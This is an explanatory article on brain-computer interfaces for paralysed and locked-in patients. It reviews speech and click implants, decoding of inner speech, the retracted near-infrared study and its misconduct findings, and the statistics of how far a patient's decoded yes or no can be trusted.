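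Press reports have conflated these figures. In its summary, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the 99% to two years of daily use, but that figure comes from the patient copying sentences aloud at about half his usual speed. A rough calculation gives a better idea of his accuracy at home. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent across words, a word accuracy of about 94% would make 53.3% of sentences of that length perfect (0.94^10.7 ≈ 0.52). Errors probably cluster in some sentences, in which case his true word accuracy would be lower.

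Harrell could also switch on a privacy mode, in which the system worked normally but saved no data, so the published figures leave out whatever he said in that mode. Otherwise, the system stored his brain signals and sentences and used them to train later decoders. The privacy mode therefore gave him some control over which conversations the researchers kept.

The participant could still move his eyes, move his neck a little, and make sounds that were very hard to understand, so he was not locked in by the usual definition. He normally used his gaze to press the on-screen buttons for correcting and rating sentences. His results are strong evidence that an implant can restore rapid conversation to someone with severe paralysis, but they come from one person and do not show how well it would work for someone who could not check the output visually.

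The same group has since worked on producing a voice without first turning the signals into text. According to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), the researchers converted the brain signals of a 46-year-old man with ALS into intelligible speech, and a 58-year-old woman who had trained as a singer sang a scale. An AI-generated summary attached to the article gives a delay of 10 milliseconds and says that 94% of words were intelligible after a reanalysis. These figures are provisional, and experts quoted in the summary want to see tests in real time. A voice like this could convey tone, which text cannot, but the user would be unable to correct a sentence before other people heard it.

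### Seven years with a single click

A much simpler implant has lasted longer. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) follows a woman with ALS who was already locked in and on a ventilator when she received the implant in 2015, at 58. Surgeons placed strips of electrodes on the surface of her brain and a transmitter in her chest. When she tried to move her right hand, the system registered a click. The computer highlighted letters or icons one after another, and she clicked when it reached the one she wanted, much as Bauby blinked when his helper reached the right letter. She could also click to call a caregiver.

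She began using the implant at home seven months after surgery, at first only outdoors, where her eye tracker worked badly. As her eye movements deteriorated, she used the implant more, and by late 2019 she had stopped using the eye tracker. From September 2020 she could also use the implant at night, for example to ask for medication or to have her airway cleared. For the next 11 months it was on for 20 to 24 hours a day.

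By then she seldom spelled. She called a caregiver with a click, then answered the caregiver's closed questions by moving the corner of her mouth, her only remaining voluntary movement. She preferred this arrangement, perhaps because it was faster or because her dry eyes made the screen hard to see. The implant let her start a conversation, which she could not do with the mouth movement. For more than three years, it was her only way to get a caregiver's attention.

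Nearly six years after the operation, her clicks became less accurate. Her mouth movements were also becoming harder to read, so when the system alerted the caregivers, they could no longer find out what she wanted. They began to doubt whether she had meant to call, first at night and later during the day. She stopped using the implant at night in October 2022 and altogether in March 2023. In the following months she also lost the mouth movements and entered the complete locked-in state.

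The equipment seems to have been working, because the electrodes still picked up a clear response when the researchers stroked her hand with a brush, even after the signal from attempted movements had almost disappeared. Brain scans eight years apart showed that she had lost much more tissue than healthy ageing would explain. Vansteensel and colleagues think the disease had destroyed nerve cells that the implant relied on, or that the shrinking brain had drawn away from electrodes fixed to the skull. She might also have become less able to concentrate on the task. Formal tests found no cognitive impairment in 2015 or 2020, but the signal declined after that.

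The accuracy figures come from research visits, and no one knows how accurate the implant was in daily life because, at her request, the system did not record her messages or errors. It is unclear how long newer implants will work as ALS progresses. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports stable signals over six to 12 months in five people with ALS whose electrodes sit inside a blood vessel of the brain, but leaves open how the disease affects the brain's motor areas. Harrell's brain signals were stable for 19 months, a short time compared with the nearly six years before the Dutch woman's control declined.

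### Decoding inner speech

Trying to speak is tiring for someone with little control over their breath or face, so some users would rather imagine the words. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied imagined speech in four people with implants, including Harrell. They first recorded brain activity while the participants tried to say, imagined, heard or read seven short words. Each word produced a similar pattern in all these conditions, but the pattern was weaker when the person only imagined the word.

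Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences, which the system decoded in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Two participants also tried the full vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%. This falls far short of free conversation, because the system could get more than half the words wrong and the researchers had chosen the sentences.

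These results also raise a privacy question. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023) argued that imagined speech probably bypasses most of the brain's speech-motor regions, so an implant there would pick up little of it. Kunz and colleagues found more overlap between imagined and attempted speech than this suggests. Even a decoder they had trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance.

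The researchers then looked for inner speech they had not asked participants to produce. They had two participants count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the counting went on. They could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. When they asked participants to think about a favourite film quotation, for example, the output was mostly gibberish.

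Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first, for people who use attempted speech, trains the decoder to ignore inner speech by giving it examples labelled as silence. The decoder can tell the two apart because trying to speak adds a distinct component to the brain activity, which was present even in a man with ALS who could move only his eyes. This safeguard worked on recorded data, but the team had not yet tried it in live use. The second, for people who use inner speech, requires them to imagine a keyword before the system decodes anything. In live tests with one participant, the system detected whether she had imagined the keyword with 98.75% accuracy, equivalent to one mistake in 80 trials. A system that ran all day would have many more opportunities to start decoding by mistake.

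Even a decoder that never made an error could output thoughts the patient didn't mean to communicate. People rehearse things they then decide not to say, repeat song lyrics in their heads, and read silently. Someone may think "I want to die" in a bad hour without wanting to tell anyone, let alone have anyone act on it. A decoder may also pick up words the patient hears. For one participant, the researchers could tell which of the seven words she was hearing 92% of the time, compared with 80% for words she was trying to say aloud. If a nurse asked such a patient "Do you want to stop?", the word "stop" in the output might come from hearing the question.

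To make a statement, a person has to convey a thought deliberately. Attempting to speak is one way, and imagining an agreed keyword can be another. Harrell's system also requires him to confirm a sentence, usually with his eyes, before the computer reads it aloud. A patient whose eyes no longer moved would have to confirm with a brain signal too, and a decoder that got the sentence wrong might also get the confirmation wrong.

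## Communication when no muscle can be moved

A person in the complete locked-in state cannot signal with even an eye movement or a twitch, so a brain-computer interface would matter more to them than to anyone else. Yet for years these interfaces worked only for people who could still move a muscle. In 1999, researchers showed that a locked-in patient could spell with brain signals, and others later succeeded with several kinds of signal. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of the published cases, which found that none of these methods had let anyone with ALS in that state communicate reliably. One patient used electrodes on the surface of the brain both before and after losing the last movement, but could communicate with them only before.

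There are two reported exceptions. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (2018) follows three people with late-stage ALS over 27 months. They watched flickering green and blue lights while a decoder detected the brain's response to the flicker. One of them lost all movement during the study and continued to answer yes/no questions through the interface. In *Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients*, Guger, Spataro and colleagues (2017) tested three completely locked-in patients with devices that vibrate on the wrists, asking them to count the vibrations on one side. Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, objected that the claim of success rested on only ten trials and that the results were no better than chance in his statistical test.

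### Why the interfaces might fail

In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer, who had helped develop the 1999 speller, proposed that goal-directed thought fades in people who have no means of acting. Psychologists call it "extinction" when a learned behaviour fades because it no longer brings a result. A completely paralysed person may try thousands of times to ask someone to turn them over, and nothing happens. According to the hypothesis, they eventually stop forming intentions, even if they still hear and understand what people say. An interface that demands deliberate effort, such as counting flashes or imagining a movement, would then have nothing to detect.

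The evidence for this came partly from rats. In the 1960s, experimenters reported that rats paralysed with curare, a drug that blocks the muscles, could learn to change functions such as their heart rate in return for a reward. Later experimenters could not reproduce the result. Birbaumer's group inferred that animals need working muscles to learn deliberate control of their bodies, and that people might too. The argument is weak because it relies on failed attempts to reproduce a result, and because a rat under curare for a few hours is not much like a person who has been paralysed for years. Chaudhary and colleagues, who included Birbaumer, called the hypothesis "highly speculative". They also said that a single completely locked-in patient with intact cognition who learned to control an interface would refute it.

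The failures have several other possible explanations. ALS can destroy brain tissue needed for thinking, as in the two patients with shrunken brains whom Gobert and colleagues examined. The brain's electrical rhythms also slow down. The dominant rhythm in a relaxed, healthy adult is usually about 10 cycles a second, but in the four patients of the 2017 study it was between 6.25 and 8. Spüler suggests that this slowing could indicate impaired thinking or an altered state of consciousness. Many of these patients also sleep at irregular hours and doze during the day, and because their faces do not move, nobody can see that they have slept through a session. Their corneas dry out and their eyelids may stay shut, so they can't use a grid of letters on a screen.

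These explanations have different implications. If poor vision is the problem, an interface that uses sound should work. If sleep is the problem, the interface should work on some days and fail on others. If the disease has destroyed the relevant brain tissue, training will not help. The Dutch woman with the click implant lost control of it while she could still move the corner of her mouth, so the loss of brain tissue explains her case better than the loss of every means of acting.

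An interface may fail because the patient does not intend to communicate, because the patient is unconscious, or because the decoder is inadequate. A failed session alone does not show which of these is the cause. Séguin and colleagues point out that doctors can establish whether a patient who cannot move any muscle is conscious only after a long delay, if at all.

### The 2017 near-infrared study

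Chaudhary and colleagues tried to avoid the need for deliberate effort, reasoning that a patient might still think "yes" or "no" automatically on hearing a simple statement, much as people nod in conversation. To detect the answer, they shone near-infrared light through the skull. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs this light differently from oxygen-poor blood, and active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood, so the light gives an indirect measure of brain activity. Soekadar, Kohl and colleagues (2021) note in *Optical brain imaging and its application to neurofeedback* that the change in the blood lags a few seconds behind the brain activity and that pulse and breathing also affect the signal. The approach was still reasonable, because healthy volunteers had operated an earlier near-infrared switch with more than 80% accuracy.

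The four patients, three women and a man, all had ALS and lived at home on ventilators. A woman of 68 had not communicated since 2010. The youngest, aged 24, had lost control of her eyes only in January 2015, and the paper describes her as on the verge of the complete locked-in state. The procedure was as follows:

1. The patient heard a relative or carer's recorded voice making a statement whose truth the team knew, such as "You were born in Berlin". Each session had 20 statements, half of them true.
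2. For 15 seconds after each statement, the patient thought "ja, ja" or "nein, nein" (yes or no) while sensors measured blood oxygen at 20 places over the front and centre of the brain.
3. A decoder learned from these examples to tell the two answers apart.
4. Once the decoder had beaten chance in three sessions in a row, the computer began to announce its verdict after each statement: "Your answer was recognized as yes", or as no.
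5. The team then asked open questions, whose answers only the patient knew.

The paper claims that more than 70% of answers were correct, and gives averages of 78.6%, 78.8% and 75.8% for the three older patients in the last two stages. These averages cover only the days on which the decoder scored above the chance threshold. They leave out one day in four for the first of these patients, one in five for the second, and two in three for the 24-year-old, whose average was 70%. The averages also include sessions of open questions, whose right answers only the patient could know.

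The open questions concerned pain, care and quality of life. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reached Via a Mind-Reading Device, Deeply Paralyzed Patients Say They Want to Live*, three patients answered yes to "I love to live" and to "Are you happy?" The team did not ask the 24-year-old open questions because her parents thought her emotionally fragile and, according to the paper, because the decoder's accuracy was low. Each of the other three had 40 or more training sessions but only two sessions of open questions, or about 40 answers. Birbaumer described the families' relief as "enormous". Some families had gone years without hearing anything from the patient. Answers like these could strongly influence a decision about whether to continue ventilation.

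The most widely reported answer, according to BBC News' *Completely 'locked-in' patients can communicate*, was to a daughter who wanted her father's blessing before she married her boyfriend. It came back "no" eight times out of ten. Chaudhary told the BBC that the team did not know why, and that the couple had married anyway. The father must have been the 61-year-old, the only man in the study, but the main text of the paper does not mention the question. Even if the BBC's count is right, it is weak evidence that he objected, because ten random answers would split at least this unevenly about one time in nine.

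### Spüler's reanalysis

Chaudhary and colleagues had published much of their data. Spüler, then a researcher at the University of Tübingen, where Birbaumer was a professor, analysed it and found a basic error in the statistics.

The original test compared the average blood response after "yes" statements with the average after "no" statements. Two averages of noisy data nearly always differ a little, so the size of the difference matters only relative to the variation in the data. The team had averaged over all trials and then over all sessions, which left one "yes" average and one "no" average for each of the 20 measurement channels. The only remaining variation was between channels, and it was small because the channels tend to rise and fall together. If a patient's blood oxygen happened to be slightly higher after the "yes" statements, most of the channels would show the difference, and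 the test would count one coincidence as up to 20 separate confirmations.

Spüler instead averaged over the channels first and then over the trials, which left one "yes" average and one "no" average for each session. This let the test account for variation between sessions, and the difference between "yes" and "no" was not significant for any patient. Averaging over channels can hide an effect confined to one part of the brain, so he also analysed each channel separately and again found no significant difference.

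He then applied the team's method to trials he had sorted into two groups at random, regardless of whether the statements were true or false. A sound test at the usual 5% level should find a significant difference between such groups in about one of every 20 shuffles. The team's method found one in all ten of his shuffles, so the significant result in the original paper is no evidence that the patients' brains responded differently to "yes" and "no".

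Spüler could not reproduce the accuracy figures either. For each patient and day, he divided the trials into ten blocks, trained a decoder on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until he had tested every block. Over 42 days, the decoder identified the right answer 49.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it was not significantly better than chance on any day.

Spüler's reanalysis has its own limits. He could not copy the team's decoder exactly, because the team had not released all its data or described the decoder in enough detail, and he could not explain how they had obtained accuracies above 70% during live sessions. Scherer (2019), in *Thought-based interaction*, a commentary on the dispute, concludes that the discrepancy must have methodological causes and warns that confirmation bias can make new evidence look better than it is. Anyone who claims to have decoded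 an answer has to show that the method works, and after the reanalysis there was no good reason to believe that any of the four patients had answered either yes or no to "I love to live".

### Misconduct findings and settlement

Spüler had first raised his concerns in April 2018. The university and the German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, each investigated. In June 2019, the university found that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had committed scientific misconduct. According to *Expression of Concern* (2019), a warning that the journal PLOS Biology attached to the paper, the alleged breaches included selecting data during collection.

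The DFG reached the same verdict in September, in *Scientific Misconduct* (2019). It found that the researchers had not filmed all the patients' examinations, contrary to what they reported in the paper. They had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, which made the evidence look more extensive than it was. They had also left out a good deal of data from every patient without making this clear, although they reported eliminating no sessions. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three, and asked them to retract the study and their published reply to Spüler.

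Birbaumer defended the work in Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in “Brain Reading” Research*, saying that the team often had to stop filming to look after the patients, for instance to suction saliva from their mouths. He said this was why they had not uploaded some of their data, which they had to declare unanalysable in the paper. He also conceded that they had not described every step of the analysis. His explanation accounts for gaps in the record, but it does not address Spüler's point about the averaging.

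The researchers stood by their data and conclusions and refused to retract, so in December 2019 the journal's editors withdrew the study in *Retraction* (2019) and the reply to Spüler in a second *Retraction* (2019). The researchers declined to sign either notice.

Birbaumer sued the DFG in 2020, and they settled in 2022. Under the terms published by DFG (2022), his sanctions would end on 1 January 2023, about 20 months early. Both sides agreed that the DFG had conducted its procedure properly. Each kept its opinion about the misconduct, and the court made no final ruling on it. Birbaumer had told a reporter "We won the case", which the DFG rejected as untrue.

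The DFG investigated how the researchers had handled and described their data, but it did not rule on whether near-infrared light could reveal a patient's answers. *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (Abdalmalak, Milej and colleagues, 2017) describes a Canadian group's attempt with a related technique. Their patient had Guillain–Barré syndrome, which attacks the nerves outside the brain, so even a clear success would reveal little about people whose brains ALS may have damaged.

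### The man who learned to control a tone

In 2022 Birbaumer, Chaudhary and colleagues reported that a completely locked-in man had spelled out sentences using a brain implant. The man, born in 1985, learned that he had ALS in August 2015 and could no longer speak or walk by the end of that year. He used an eye tracker until August 2017, when he could no longer hold his gaze steady. His family then read his eye movements as he chose letters from a paper chart. When the movements became too faint to see, he used electrodes that detected them, and he spelled this way until February 2019. A month later, surgeons implanted two small arrays of 64 electrodes each in parts of his brain that control movement (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*).

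He had foreseen that he would lose his eye movements and had asked for another way to communicate. He agreed to the operation himself while he could still answer with his eyes. Two of the doctors visited him at home and talked at length with his wife and sister, who were legally responsible for him, to make sure he really wanted it. The wife and sister then gave written permission, and a family judge reviewed the documents and visited him before approving the operation.

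For almost three months, the team could not get an answer from him through the implant. They asked him to answer simple questions as he had with his eyes, and to try or imagine moving his hand, tongue or feet, but found no consistent signal. The electrodes did pick up a response when someone else moved his fingers.

On the 86th day the team changed its approach and let him hear his own brain activity. The computer turned the firing rate of a few nerve cells into a tone, which rose when they fired faster and fell when they slowed. It then played a high or low target tone, and he tried to match it with his own. He changed the tone at his first attempt and matched a target for the first time on day 98. He then used a high tone, held briefly, to answer "yes" and a low one to answer "no". To spell, he answered yes or no as a synthesised voice offered groups of letters, and then each letter in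 the group he had chosen. He was spelling freely from day 106.

In the training rounds just before he spelled, he matched the target in 4,936 of 5,700 trials, or 86.6%. His error rates for high and low tones were almost the same, so he was not just giving one answer every time. The 86.6% overstates his accuracy, because the team usually let him go on to spelling only after he got at least 80% of a round right, and otherwise adjusted the settings and tried again. But luck cannot explain his results. Someone guessing at random would get 16 or more out of 20 right in about seven of the 1,176 rounds he did over the whole study, whereas he reached that level in roughly 230 of the 281 rounds just before spelling.

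Over about a year, the team held sessions on 135 days:

| Outcome | Days |
|---|---|
| He spelled something intelligible | 44 |
| He tried to spell, but the result was not intelligible | 63 |
| He did not control the tone well enough to start | 28 |

On the 44 good days, he averaged about two hours of spelling and 131 characters a day. He produced slightly more than one character a minute, so a five-letter word and a space took him about five and a half minutes, compared with about two minutes a word for Bauby.

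On his second day of free spelling, he began by thanking Birbaumer and his team. Many of his later messages were about his care. He wanted his head kept straight, gel on his eyes more often, and "no shirts but socks" for the night. He asked for goulash soup, curry with potatoes and a beer, all of which had to go through his feeding tube. He asked for an album by the band Tool to be played loud. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him and invited him to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*. He also suggested improvements to the speller, and one day he asked why the team couldn't leave it on.

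These messages are better evidence of deliberate communication than his scores with the tones. His nerve cells might have responded automatically to hearing a high or low target. When he was spelling, he heard no target tone indicating which letter to choose, and random choices among 30 options would not produce "kein shirt aber socken". Some messages needed interpretation, such as the request for the album, which reads "wili ch tool balbum mal laut hoerenzn". The three people who judged whether the messages were intelligible had all co-written the paper, and the family or an experimenter agreed on the meaning of misspelled words. How well he controlled the tones only weakly predicted whether the spelling that followed would make sense, with a correlation of 0.28.

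Readers may hesitate to trust the result because the earlier study was retracted. This time the researchers made the firing rates and the computer's event log public, so anyone who doubts the spelling can check it, as Spüler checked the near-infrared data.

### Where the case leaves the hypothesis

A patient like this refutes the fading-thought hypothesis by the standard that Birbaumer's group set in 2017. He could not communicate with any muscle, but he learned to control an interface and used it to make plans. The case doesn't rule out every version of the hypothesis, because he was without communication for only about four months, between losing the eye system and spelling with the implant. Intentions might still fade over a period as long as that of the 68-year-old woman in the earlier study, who had been silent for years.

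He may not have lost all movement, either. When the researchers re-examined recordings from his eye muscles, they found small differences between "yes" and "no", but these appeared only over tens of trials and varied too much between sessions to be useful. They acknowledge that more sensitive measurements might reveal some remaining control, in which case he would not have been completely locked in. No generally accepted definition separates the locked-in state from the completely locked-in state, and in practice doctors decide by whether the patient can still communicate.

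His brain was also in better condition than those of Gobert's two patients, with no shrinkage on a scan before the operation. An implant may work for patients like him but not for patients like them, and one case cannot show how many patients belong to each group. His difficulties on most days could also have causes such as poor alertness or damaged nerve connections, which the paper considers alongside the possible effects of getting no sensation back from his muscles.

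The 86 days of failure are relevant to every other patient in whom an interface has detected nothing. This patient probably had messages for his family and carers throughout that period, since he began spelling them within weeks of the change in method. If the team had given up on day 85, his case would have looked like further evidence that thought fades in the complete locked-in state.

Replication would require another person who has lost all movement and, preferably, a different team. The long-term successes described in *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) do not meet this standard, because all three people could still move some muscles while they used their implants. They were Harrell, the Dutch woman, and a man with severely slurred speech who controlled a computer for three months with six spoken commands decoded from his brain activity.

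## How certain a yes or no can be

The requests that the completely locked-in man spelled out were evidence that he was communicating. A single "yes" is not enough to show this, because a channel that has stopped working may still produce a "yes" half the time. Before acting on a "yes", the people around a patient need to know how often the channel is right and how likely it was, before they asked, that the patient had that wish.

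### How many control questions are enough

If a channel carries no information, each control question comes out right half the time, like a coin toss. Ten tosses can fall in 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely ways. Only one of these has all ten right, 10 have nine right and 45 have eight right. Guessing therefore gives:

- 10 of 10 right in 1 of 1,024 tests, or 0.1%
- 9 or more right in 11 of 1,024 tests, or 1.1%
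- 8 or more right in 56 of 1,024 tests, or 5.5%

A stricter pass mark also fails more patients who really are answering. A channel that is right 86.6% of the time would score at least eight out of ten in 86% of tests, at least nine in 60%, and ten in only 24%. Asking more questions is a better way to rule out luck. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, guessing succeeds in only 0.6% of tests, and the same channel still passes 88% of the time. However, more questions take more of the patient's energy. At 36 seconds an answer, the slower pace that Séguin's team allowed for patients, 20 control questions take 12 minutes.

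Passing the test shows that some information is getting through, but it is a poor measure of how much. A score of eight out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%, and even ten out of ten is compatible with 70%. Repeating the test also makes a pass by chance more likely. A team that runs a ten-question test on each of ten days, through a channel that carries no information, has a 43% chance of scoring eight or more at least once. Readers cannot see this when a report gives only the successful days, as the retracted near-infrared study did for its averages.

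Half of the test questions should have "no" as the right answer, and all of them should be about facts the patient is certain to know. The person who reads the signal should not know the answers, or they may see what they expect. In *See, Hear, or Feel*, Nagels-Coune, Riecke and colleagues (2021) kept their volunteers' true answers in a closed envelope until they had analysed the recordings. Even a perfect score on such questions does not show that a patient can make a decision about treatment, because knowing whether your name is Philippe is much easier than deciding whether to stay on a ventilator.

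### What one "yes" is worth

A channel can pass its control questions easily and still produce misleading answers to a question about something rare. As an illustration, not an estimate for any real patient, suppose that 7% of a group of patients wish to die, which is the share who expressed a wish for euthanasia in a French survey of locked-in people. Suppose also that the channel is right 86.6% of the time, a figure taken from the completely locked-in man's tone matching, not from his answers.

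If 1,000 such patients were asked "Do you wish to die?", about 61 of the 70 who do would be recorded as answering "yes". So would about 125 (13.4%) of the 930 who don't. Only 61 of the 186 "yes" answers, or 33%, would be correct. The channel's error rate is about one in seven, but two-thirds of the "yes" answers would be false because far more patients don't wish to die than do.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result for any numbers. If b is the starting probability, a is the accuracy and the patient gives n independent "yes" answers in a row, then:

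P(wish, given n "yes" answers) = b × a^n / [b × a^n + (1 − b) × (1 − a)^n]

For one "yes", this is 0.07 × 0.866 / (0.07 × 0.866 + 0.93 × 0.134) = 0.0606 / 0.1852, or about 33%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | After one "yes" | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 30% | 73% |
| 7% | 33% | 76% | 95% |
| 20% | 62% | 91% | 99% |
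| 50% | 87% | 98% | More than 99% |

The starting probability matters a great deal when the patient has given one answer, and much less after three. In this example, it also makes a "no" far more trustworthy than a "yes". A single "no" lowers the probability of a wish to die from 7% to about 1%.

The starting probability should come from everything people know about the patient, and a survey figure is only a place to begin. With the survey figure alone, a patient who holds the rarer wish has to say it three times to be believed, which may seem unfair. If someone wrote, while they could still type, that they would want ventilation to end once their eyes failed, a starting probability of 50% might be more reasonable, and one "yes" would then raise it to 87%. The survey figure also comes from people who could still answer a questionnaire. Nobody knows the figure for people in the complete locked-in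 state.

The formula assumes that the channel misreads "yes" and "no" equally often. If it correctly registers 95% of real "yes" answers but only 78.2% of real "no" answers, its average accuracy is still 86.6%, but one "yes" raises the probability from 7% to only 25%. If the two figures are swapped, one "yes" raises it to 54%. Teams should report a channel's accuracy for "yes" and for "no" separately, not just the average.

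### When asking again does not help

The jump from 33% to 95% depends on errors being independent, and some are. In *See, Hear, or Feel*, six healthy women answered questions with four options by imagining that they were drawing when their option came up, while sensors measured blood oxygen with near-infrared light. A single attempt identified the right option 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Nagels-Coune and colleagues pooled several attempts at the same question, accuracy rose to 85% because unrelated fluctuations in the blood partly cancelled out.

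Other errors recur when the question is repeated, so three "yes" answers affected by them are no stronger evidence than one. A patient who has misheard the question will give the same wrong answer each time, as will one who finds "yes" easier to produce than "no" or who answers "yes" to please the person asking. If a sensor slips during the session, the signals match the decoder's training examples less closely, and the decoder may start to classify every answer as "yes".

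Suppose instead that half the errors in the example are lasting. In 6.7% of cases, the patient or the decoder has the question the wrong way round, which reverses every answer. The other errors are random, and any single answer still has an 86.6% chance of being correct. One "yes" still gives a probability of 33%, but three now give only about 45%, compared with 95% if the answers were independent. Further repeats do not raise the probability, because by then almost all of the remaining doubt comes from errors that repetition cannot remove.

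### Finding the errors that repeat

To find a lasting error, the partner has to change something about the question, the day or the equipment. The table lists five ways to do this. They are based on how the errors arise, and no trial has compared them in locked-in patients.

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed wording | A bias towards "yes" or "no" | A misunderstanding that affects both wordings |
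| Control questions mixed in with the real ones | A drifting decoder, or a patient who has fallen asleep | Trouble understanding the harder question |
| Sessions on different days | A badly placed sensor, sedation, a passing mood | A fault that is there every day, such as deafness in one ear |
| A second channel | A fault in one decoder | A misunderstanding on the patient's part |
| A "no answer" category | A weak signal that the decoder would otherwise force into "yes" or "no" | A clear signal for the wrong answer |

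The partner might reverse the wording, as Uruma's team did, by asking "Do you want to stay on the ventilator?" and later "Do you want to come off the ventilator?" A decoder stuck on "yes" would give contradictory answers. But a patient who thinks "come off" means a few minutes' break for suctioning may answer both questions consistently and still be misunderstood. "Do you want to stop?" is worse because it could refer to the session. To avoid such misunderstandings, the partner has to spell out what will happen.

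Control questions at the start of a session cannot reveal a fault that begins later. In Séguin's study, for example, the device began announcing answers unrelated to the patients' brain signals after the tenth trial. If every second or third question is a control, the partner can see roughly when the channel failed and discard the answers to real questions from that point on.

The value of testing on different days depends on the patient. The six healthy women were almost equally accurate on three consecutive days (86%, 86% and 83%). The man with the brain implant and the man in Liège both succeeded in some sessions and failed in others, so one bad session means little for patients like them. The team should decide beforehand how many sessions to hold, since otherwise it may stop at the first one that gives the answer it hoped for.

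A second channel is most useful when its errors have different causes from the first's, as with a brain signal and an eye movement. Even then, two channels may disagree because one of them missed a response. *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following* compared two tasks in the same type of brain scanner, one based on hand squeezing and the other on imagining a game of tennis. Their results agreed on whether someone was following commands in only six of ten healthy people and five of ten patients. The healthy people were all conscious, so each disagreement among them meant that one task had failed to detect a conscious person.

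A decoder that has to output "yes" or "no" will output one even if the patient is asleep. Setting a threshold is safer, so that the decoder reports "yes" or "no" only when it is, say, 90% confident, and otherwise reports "no answer". This leaves more questions unanswered, but a partner can ask those again, whereas they would have no reason to repeat a question after a false "yes".

### Questions to patients thought to be unconscious

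Researchers have also tried yes/no questions with patients who seemed to be in a vegetative state. A false answer is even more serious for these patients because there is no behaviour to check it against. Awareness that shows up in brain measurements but not in behaviour is called covert awareness. In the first reported case, in 2006, researchers told a 23-year-old woman to imagine playing tennis or walking from room to room in her house, and a scanner detected activity in the same brain areas as in healthy people.

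Monti and colleagues (2010) extended the test to 54 patients with disorders of consciousness, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. Four of the 23 patients diagnosed as vegetative responded to the commands. The researchers then asked one man six yes-or-no questions about his family and his past. He was to imagine tennis for "yes" and walking through his house for "no", tasks that activate different parts of the brain. He answered five questions correctly; five guesses would all be right one time in 32. On the sixth question, the scan showed almost no activity in either area, so the researchers could not read an answer. A decoder limited to "yes" and "no" would have reported one of them anyway.

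Critics wondered whether a word such as "tennis" might set off the brain activity automatically. Weijer, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury*, reply that the activity lasted for 30 seconds, until the patient heard "relax", and that it appeared in areas involved in movement and navigation, not in those that process sound. Some of the group ran these experiments, but their argument is good. The patient's correct answers are even stronger evidence, because an automatic response to "tennis" could not reflect facts such as which country the patient last visited.

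Another man, whom doctors had presumed vegetative for 12 years, answered 12 questions over several scanning sessions. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, reports that the man correctly identified his name, the year, where he was, and the name of his support worker, whom he had met only after his accident. The last is an especially good control question because he could not have answered it from old memories. He also answered that he was not in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television. Graham counts all 12 answers as correct, but nobody else could know whether the man was in pain, so the control questions make that answer credible but do not confirm it.

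Researchers have rarely been able to check an answer of this kind directly. Abdalmalak and colleagues did so with their patient, a man of 75 whose Guillain–Barré syndrome had left him unable to move anything except his eyes, and those by only a few millimetres. Before he became locked in he had asked the doctors not to sedate him in that state, so he was alert enough to take part. The procedure was as follows:

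1. He imagined playing tennis for 30 seconds at a time, with rests in between, while the team measured blood oxygen in the areas of the brain that plan movement.
2. The team asked whether a name was his own, whether he was in pain and whether he felt safe. He was to imagine tennis for "yes" and to relax for "no".
3. The team repeated each question five times, which took five and a half minutes.
4. Straight afterwards, someone held his eyelids open and he answered the same questions with his eyes, up and down for "yes" and side to side for "no".

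Both channels indicated that the name was his, that he was not in pain and that he felt safe. This is encouraging, but two unrelated channels would agree on all three questions by chance one time in eight. The only control question was the one about his name, and its correct answer was "yes". The team did not also ask about a false name, because they wanted to save time and avoid tiring him.

The rule for reading the signal also made a "yes" more likely, because activity at any one of four measuring points counted as "yes". If each point had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm 34% of the time. None of the four points showed activity for the question about pain, so he was probably not imagining tennis. That fits "no", but he may also have stopped listening, and only his eyes could show which was true.

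### The dispute over EEG

Scanners are expensive and patients have to travel to them, so in 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues looked for the same evidence with EEG, the scalp recordings that P300 spellers also use. They asked 16 patients diagnosed as vegetative to imagine moving a hand in some blocks of trials and their toes in others. They trained a decoder on most of the blocks to distinguish the two tasks, then tested it on a pair of blocks they had held back. They concluded that three of the 16 were following the commands.

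Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues obtained the data and reached the opposite conclusion in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*. The original test treated each trial as independent. But EEG signals drift as a patient becomes drowsy or tenses the scalp muscles, so trials close together in time resemble each other whatever the patient is thinking. If a patient's scalp muscles were tense throughout a "hand" block, the decoder could identify every trial in that block, and the test would count one coincidence many times. Spüler later found the same kind of mistake in the near-infrared study, involving measurement channels instead of trials.

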